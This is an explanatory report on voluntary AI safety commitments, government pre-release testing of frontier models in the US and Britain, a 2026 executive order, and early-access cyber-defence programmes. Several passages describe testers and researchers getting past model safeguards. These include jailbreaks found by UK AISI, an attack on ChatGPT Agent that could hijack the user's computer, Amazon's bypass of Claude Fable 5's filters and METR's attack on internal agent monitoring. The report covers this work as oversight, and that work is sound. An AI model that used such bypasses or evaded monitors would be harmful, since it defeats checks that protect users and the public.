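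This is a good defence of the study as a test of accountability, but the scores are a much weaker measure of conduct. An average of 17% on weight security is strong evidence that the public can't tell whether the weights are safe, but little evidence about whether they actually are safe.

The scores also don't show what difference signing made, because nobody scored companies that hadn't signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. As with Responsible Care, companies chose whether to join, so members may have behaved well before they joined.

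### The promise made at Seoul

The Seoul signatories repeated most of the White House list as existing good practice and added a more demanding promise, set out in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" and explain how it would keep its models below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

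Suppose a company decides it won't tolerate a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, then finds in testing that its new model can. The company trains the model to refuse, adds filters and tests it again. If testers can still get the instructions, the company can't release the model. If even keeping the model is too dangerous, perhaps because a foreign intelligence service could steal it, the company has to stop developing it.

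This is more specific than anything in the White House text, but the company makes every judgement itself. It chooses the thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", runs the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so it can comply without letting any of them check its work. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information from the public if disclosure would do disproportionate harm.

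The Seoul signatories came from more countries than the White House group. They included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later, but DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, did not.

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tracked which companies have published policies. In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 of the 20 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and G42.

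xAI, Elon Musk's company, had published only a draft by the time of the Paris summit. It gave itself until 10 May to finish the framework and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That left 12 companies with a framework for severe risks, the same number as in March. The Seoul text has no penalty for missing the deadline, and the late companies evidently felt little pressure to catch up.

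The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded just after the summit that most of the original signatories had not fully kept their commitments. Meta was one of them. It had published a framework, but the commitments required more than that.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI judged the 12 frameworks by standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Many of the commitments were so vague that a reader couldn't predict what the company would do or determine later whether it had done it.

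These standards come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as frontier AI. But they calculated that a company copying the best feature of each rival's framework would score 54%. Inexperience therefore can't explain the whole gap, because at least one company had already worked out how to do each of those things.

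These scores rate documents and don't measure how faithfully companies follow them. Checking that would take access to a company's tests and decisions, and some outsiders have had a little. In early 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. This is closer to an INPO inspection than to a review of published documents. However, a nuclear operator that turns INPO away still has to deal with a regulator, while the Seoul text does not oblige AI companies to admit anyone.

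### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had a safety framework before the Seoul summit. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it promised to pause development of a model if its safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

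The company's reason, as the headline suggests, was that it didn't want to slow down while a rival carried on. There is a serious argument for this. If only the careful developer stops, a less careful one soon reaches the same capabilities. The public then faces much the same danger, and the careful developer has less influence over what happens next. This is the free-riding problem from the example of the eight companies.

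Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The case against the new condition is also strong. A promise to pause matters most when the race is close, because companies are then most tempted to cut corners. A developer with a six-month lead could pause for three months and still be ahead, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind, and under the new condition it could carry on. If every developer adopted the same condition, it would bind at most one of them at any time, since two companies can't both be well ahead of the field, and it would bind none of them in a close race.

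The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a company with reckless rivals. Signatories may change their approach over time if they explain why in public, so Anthropic could argue that it has only revised how it meets the commitment. But the promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model is the commitment itself, and a company that went ahead with such a model because of a competitor would struggle to argue that it had kept that promise.

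In return, the company's new policy relies more on published Risk Reports. METR reviewed the section of the February 2026 report on the risks of AI automating research. Outsiders may learn more from these reports than from a promise that had never required a major sacrifice from the company. However, disclosure doesn't stop a dangerous model, and the company can change this part of the policy too. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from February 2026 or later.

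A binding rule would avoid some of this difficulty, because a developer that had to pause would know that its rivals faced the same duty. A joint agreement could do the same if each company could verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic had neither, which makes the decision easier to understand. Other companies' promises to pause deserve scepticism, because those companies face the same competition and most of their frameworks scored far lower.

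### What the pledges achieved

The clearest achievement is the set of frameworks. Signatories had agreed to publish them by the Paris summit, and several companies did so in the days before it, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. This is better evidence than the White House scores because it links a new action to a particular promise, and anyone could check whether signatories had kept it.

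The commitments also gave governments language they could reuse. The Seoul signatories repeated parts of the White House text almost word for word, including the promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The 2023 executive order briefly turned a promise to share information into a legal duty. California's SB 53 later required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. Amazon executive Shannon Kellogg said in 2024 that the White House commitments had been a foundation for work with governments around the world.

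Supporters told Transformer that pledges were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let officials see possible policies in use. The frameworks support this to some extent, since legislators could read a dozen attempts to define an unacceptable risk and see where the companies had been vague before writing their own requirements.

It is much harder to show that the pledges made AI safer. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that companies had adopted "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. He pointed out that even when a company claims to have tested a model thoroughly, outsiders often don't know what it tested for or what it found. Chris Painter of METR thought voluntary testing couldn't be enough indefinitely and AI would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

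There is little evidence that the pledges also made legislation look less urgent, although they may have. The Biden administration kept asking Congress for a law after the companies had signed, and issued a binding order within months. The change of president most visibly weakened the threat of federal regulation. The companies' promises still stood, but they had much less reason to fear the consequences of breaking them.

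## Government testing of AI models before release in the United States and Britain

The pledges of 2023 and 2024 mostly left companies to test their own models and describe the results. Since 2024, some companies have also let government staff test models before release. In the United States, a small centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, does this testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

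Government testers have found serious flaws in AI models, and companies have fixed them. But neither institute can stop a release, and companies give them access voluntarily. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which showed that the government could block a model by other means. By November, the American testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

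### How a testing agreement works

The company first gives testers access to a model it hasn't released. It doesn't have to hand over the weights, because testers can send questions and tasks to a model running on the company's own computers. When CAISI announced new agreements in May 2026, it said developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers use these versions to learn what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be dangerous if someone steals its weights or tricks it into helping. Testers use the ordinary version to learn how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

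Government employees run the tests at public expense, so the company neither pays nor appoints the testers. CAISI's staff can bring in experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security. Some of the relevant knowledge is secret, so the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A company can't easily do this testing alone, since few of its employees may know which details of a weapon or a cyberattack the government considers most sensitive.

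The company worries about leaks of an unreleased product, and the government worries about leaks of classified information. A presidential order of June 2026 lists the protections a company can expect when it shares a model, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, checks against disloyal insiders and limits on how officials use what they receive.

Testers then report to the company and share what they have learned within the government. The public has no right to see the results. The agreements, as CAISI describes them, do not include a veto, and CAISI refers only to "voluntary product improvements". If testers find a serious problem two days before a launch, they can warn other officials and urge the company to wait, but the company decides whether to release the model.

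### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024. They promised the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each model within weeks of its release.

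The agreements continued after January 2025, when President Trump removed the legal duty to share safety test results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the centre's new name that June as a move away from regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the centre's main work of testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons stayed much the same.

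On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not yet released.

Companies had reason to sign because they got a single point of contact in the government and free access to expertise that they would struggle to hire. They also faced the threat of regulation, as reports had emerged a day before the announcement that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release.

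Meta, which also develops advanced models, was not among the five signatories, although Tom's Hardware described them as all of the major American frontier laboratories. The agreements did not penalise companies for staying out. Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress to repeal a law.

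### How Britain's institute compares

Britain started before the United States. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should help test their models, and the British government founded its institute. The companies were slow to follow through. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. That June, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release, and the institute shared its results with the Americans.

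UK AISI has much more money than the American centre. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. That implies a British budget of around $80 million, which is consistent with the £66 million a year that UK AISI has reported. UK AISI has also said it employs more than 100 technical staff. If each tester cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the American allocation would cover only 40, with nothing left for computing.

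The two institutes differ less in their access to models than in their budgets. Both depend on the companies' consent, and UK AISI is not a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes unreleased safeguards to attack, as well as versions of models that don't refuse requests. A company with most of its staff and customers in the United States has less to fear from the British government than from the American one, so UK AISI relies more than the American institute on being useful to such companies.

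UK AISI publishes more about its methods and findings, but often doesn't disclose how each company's models performed. In May 2024 it reported that five models, identified only by colours, were all vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, without revealing which company had made each one. A December 2025 report drew on tests of more than 30 models and described trends without ranking products. This lets companies share models with less fear of embarrassment. However, customers can't use the results to choose a safer product, so publication puts little commercial pressure on the worst performer.

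### Flaws that government testers found

In September 2025 OpenAI described two weaknesses that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of misleading the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using and acted as the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

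CAISI had early access to the system but found these weaknesses while testing the released version. Testing after release may catch problems that a short test before release misses, which is a good reason for the agreements to cover both.

UK AISI concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and some of these reports led OpenAI to change the safeguards. Anthropic reported that month that the institutes had also found ways around the filters meant to stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign part of the system.

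These cases are better evidence than most of what companies publish about voluntary commitments, because outsiders found a specific fault and the company changed something. But the accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to describe a warning they ignored. Nobody has published how many problems the institutes reported and what share the companies fixed before release.

Safeguards show some signs of progress. UK AISI's December 2025 report compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the newer model's. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Government testing probably contributed to the improvement, but companies were also doing their own research, and the comparison doesn't show how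 much each helped.

A reassuring result may also come from a weak test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the agent's final result. If an agent is booking a flight, for example, the test checks whether the booking is correct and may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

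### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company gave access only to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Trump administration, which had promised to avoid burdensome rules for AI, now had to decide how to handle models that could help attack the country's computers.

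President Trump's answer was the order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review for the most capable models, which works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and choose the score above which a model needs special attention.
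2. A developer can ask the government to check whether a model it is still building passes that threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks, decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model". The director has to consult other officials first.
4. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, whom the government can help choose.

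Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer less, and they end when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a biological weapon would not qualify, although CAISI could still test for that danger under its own agreements.

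The order puts the NSA in charge of designation, while the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, only has to be consulted on the design. There is a good case for this, because the NSA knows far more than NIST about how foreign governments break into networks. But the NSA works in secret, so outsiders can learn less about its judgements than about those of a centre that published reports.

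Classifying a benchmark helps stop companies from training a model to do badly on it and attackers from learning what the government is worried about. But a developer may then not know whether its model is covered until officials tell it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests secret while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether they face a review.

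*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order rules out a licence but creates a government test that a licensing system would need, one that determines whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could later attach a legal duty to the test, but until then a company can refuse to take part without breaking any rule.

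### Why 90 days became 30

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. According to Just Security, Trump withdrew that draft hours before a signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies as they compete with China. The version he signed cut the period to 30 days and added the clause against licensing. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

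Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft from the Trump administration would have made the review mandatory. Just Security says that neither the draft Trump withdrew nor the order he signed did so. These accounts can both be right if the mandatory version came before the draft he withdrew.

The loss of 60 days could matter a great deal for rare flaws. Suppose a flaw lets one attack in every 1,000 succeed, and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that testers miss it altogether in $n$ attempts is

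$$P_{\text{miss}} = (1 - 0.001)^{n}$$

If a team can make 500 attempts in 30 days, it has a 61% chance of missing the flaw. With 1,500 attempts in 90 days, the chance falls to 22%. Real testers learn from failed attempts and can automate much of the work, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. A bigger team could also make up for a shorter testing period, but the American centre can't afford one.

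Delaying a release also means that a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model loses revenue every day it can't sell it, and that defenders wait longer for a tool that could help them find flaws in their own software. Ninety days is a long time in an industry where companies release new models every few months. Thirty days may be a reasonable compromise if testers can build on their knowledge of the company's earlier models.

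### The framework stays secret

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Companies could learn about the rules in a meeting closed to the public, because officials planned to discuss the framework with industry partners on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

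The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It had not appeared by 13 October either, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a participating company could still share a model with a foreign government. The last question matters to Britain because UK AISI depends on receiving American models before release.

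The government keeps far more secret than it needs to protect a secret benchmark. It could publish the time limits, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the procedure for disputes without revealing any test questions. Mondaq notes that the order itself has no criteria for choosing the partners, so a company that suspects officials of favouring a rival has no standard to cite against them.

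### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company did not release to the general public. To make Fable safe enough for wider use, Anthropic added safeguards that sent risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.

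Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, would need an approved export licence to use them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

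The government acted after reviewing a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to look for weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic argued that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses and that the method did not unlock Mythos's special abilities.

The company then trained a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards. The public knows their judgement only through Anthropic, which says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI considered the old safeguards as strong as the new ones, it is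 hard to see why the model had to go offline.

The Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

The suspension was separate from the order's review. The agencies had until August to design that framework, the controls rested on separate export powers, and Amazon had found the flaw. CAISI's role was to test the safeguards after the dispute had begun. Section 3(c) did not protect Anthropic, because it provides only that nothing in "this section" creates a licence. Agencies can still use their powers under other laws.

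### Whether the review amounts to a licence

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of to the public as planned. It said officials had asked for the limited release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

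The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since companies now know what can happen if they displease the government. The centre is a liberal think tank, and its vice president Adam Conner, who wrote the October article on the framework's open questions, is a critic of the administration. But the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours faster technological progress, had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Lutnick's statement that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 supports both arguments.

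There is a strong case for calling the arrangement a licence based on its effects, but a weaker one based on its form. A company applying for an ordinary licence can read the standard, expect a decision within a set time and appeal a refusal. Nothing published in October gave AI companies any of these rights. OpenAI also complied with a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order, so there is no way to know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

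Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require a permit without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Export controls rest on existing law, but that law concerns what foreigners may receive. It is unclear whether it can support a general system for approving American models, and Anthropic settled with the government instead of testing the question in court.

In this episode, the government punished Anthropic even though the company had signed a testing agreement in 2024 and renegotiated it in 2026. In Dawson and Segerson's example, by contrast, the threatened tax depended on a clear target. If the government may punish even a cooperative company, other companies have a reason to please officials but less reason to sign an agreement or keep to its terms.

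There was reason to suspect that politics played a part. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later paused the designation, and the litigation continued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing early partners against companies in conflict with the administration. None of this proves that officials restricted Fable for political reasons. Amazon had reported a real bypass, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same.

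The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only if the executive discloses its decision and the company can challenge the restriction in court. Congress could also override the restriction. The executive could still act quickly, a power it lacks under voluntary agreements, but would find it harder to use that power for favours or revenge.

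### CAISSI's leadership and independence

In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director of the testing centre and pushed him out four days later. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. When the Associated Press published its account in November, NIST's head was also serving as the centre's acting director.

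The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that asks for a stronger examiner may sincerely want safer AI, but it also benefits if a respected public body can vouch for its models.

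On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the report, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the centre.

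The White House did not answer the news agency's questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates federal work on AI, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the risks, and would ensure American leadership. An unnamed White House official had earlier mentioned coordination problems to The Information. Such problems could plausibly explain the change, given how many agencies the June order involved.

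Some people think closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. They may be right, and influence matters because warnings are of little use if nobody reads them. But critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the industry or the president. Officials could do this without altering test results, by overruling CAISSI's experts as FAA managers could overrule theirs at Boeing's urging. Public reports would make such interference easier to spot, but CAISSI had stopped releasing them.

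Unlike INPO, CAISI doesn't rely on the companies it examines for money or leaders, but its leaders can be dismissed by an administration that wants American companies to win the AI race. A government tester can therefore be independent of the industry and still answer to officials who promote it. It would help to give the director a fixed term, have Congress set the budget, and require CAISI to publish at least a summary of each evaluation.

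Government testing is still needed even when companies use private evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent firms that check their safety practices, but companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that it was unclear what role government testing would have if companies also hired their own examiners. One answer is that only the government can combine classified knowledge with the power to act on what it learns.

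The arrangements for what happens after a failure depend just as much on goodwill. Ten practices for handling AI incidents, dated 16 October 2026, are voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because doing so can spare them a fine or a suspended licence, and AI companies will need some comparable reason to report theirs. According to Tech Policy Press, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

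## Early access to powerful models and shared cyber defence

An AI model that can find flaws in software helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. If defenders get the model first, they have a chance to repair their systems before attackers have one as good. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all set up programmes based on this head start. Only participants get early access, and they can use it at once, so companies have a reason to join even without a threat of regulation.

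These programmes have found flaws much faster than people can fix them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. A federal clearinghouse meant to help with the backlog opened in July, but officials don't appear to have published any results by December.

### How companies give defenders early access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme of the same name on 7 April, together with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it was built around. Anthropic named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government,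 Anthropic said it would add about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic chose the participants. Open-source maintainers could apply, but the April announcement gave no criteria for anyone else. Participants shared up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. In return, partners would use the model for defence and share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The announcement mentioned no outside verification and no penalty for partners that kept their findings to themselves.

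OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, relied more on checking identities. Individuals could verify who they were, companies could request access for a whole team, and OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. This approach can admit a two-person security firm that would not appear on a list of critical companies, but a verified user can still misuse the model or lose control of their account. OpenAI has been more selective with some models, such as GPT-5.6, which had a limited release in June.

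OpenAI also searches for flaws itself. In October it used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most of the world's servers use. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the model produced hundreds of working attacks that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine. OpenAI said it was reporting the flaws and submitting patches, starting with the most critical.

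Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach that month by expanding its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access. Security professionals can apply for these levels, and Anthropic said Glasswing members would move into one of them.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

In an update on 22 May, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 400 of them in its own systems. Mozilla, testing the same model, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version. Most partners' results appear only in Anthropic's total, so outsiders can't check them.

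Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. A flaw in one of these projects normally goes through five steps:

1. The model finds a possible flaw and estimates how serious it is.
2. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw and rates it again.
3. Anthropic checks for an existing fix and sends the maintainers a detailed report.
4. The maintainers write and release a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw.
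5. Everyone who uses the software installs the patch.

The table shows how far the flaws that the model rated high or critical had got by 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
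| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic passed on 175 of the 530 reports without checking them, because some maintainers had asked to receive reports straight away. It expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws to prove serious if the unchecked flaws resembled the checked ones. The true number would be lower if reviewers had started with the most convincing cases.

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But it acknowledged that it was adding to the work of overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Its spending did little to relieve them. It offered up to $100 million in credits, much of it for finding flaws, and gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

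The number of flaws is also a poor measure of danger. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. Jay Gazlay, who manages software vulnerabilities there, said in October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He advised agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Glasswing's results would be more informative if Anthropic could estimate how many of the flaws attackers would have used.

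A patch protects only the people who install it. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in the Linux kernel for which a Claude model had written a working attack. Kernel developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but most organisations get Linux from a distributor, and on 31 October two of the largest, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still working on their fixes. Hackaday reports that by then a security researcher had seen what looked like someone searching the internet for vulnerable servers.

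Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) cites an EU survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Delay is sometimes reasonable, because a patch can break something else. In a CBS News interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed security patches for outages at large banks in November.

### The government's clearinghouse

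President Trump's order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which ones were real and help distribute patches. On 14 July the White House announced it under the name Gold Eagle.

Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Treasury's leading role is unusual, since CISA already coordinates reports of software flaws. The Treasury may be leading partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that fears for bank payment systems helped draw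 Bessent into AI policy.

A company or researcher reports a flaw through VINCE, an online system. Software sorts the reports and removes duplicates, then analysts contact the supplier of the affected product and coordinate the fix and public warning. Carnegie Mellon University developed VINCE and ran it until 17 September, when CISA switched to a new version that it manages itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026).

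Removing duplicates would help the maintainers who complained to Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, saw value in checking and merging reports before they reached maintainers. But in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts for a programme of this size. She also doubted that the government could coordinate the search itself, because researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked.

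Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told the same publication that there was "no need for the government to step in". IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard had started their own coordination projects. Chainguard's head, Dan Lorenc, still thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Government agencies know which infrastructure foreign spies and criminals are targeting, so they can help operators decide what to patch first.

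Companies may be reluctant to give Gold Eagle the information it needs. A lawyer cited in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) said a bank that reports an unfixed flaw could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former government security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that came forward. In July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the main legal protections for sharing cyber information were due to expire on 30 September.

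Storing details of unpatched flaws in one place also creates a target for attackers. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that in late November an intruder gained access to some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau. The intrusion wasn't a breach of Gold Eagle, but companies deciding whether to send details of their flaws to the Treasury-led programme have reason to ask about it.

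### What Gold Eagle had done by December 2026

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, without giving numbers or naming companies. On 28 October, Gazlay said it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. On 2 December, the government described a wider effort to bring together AI developers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026).

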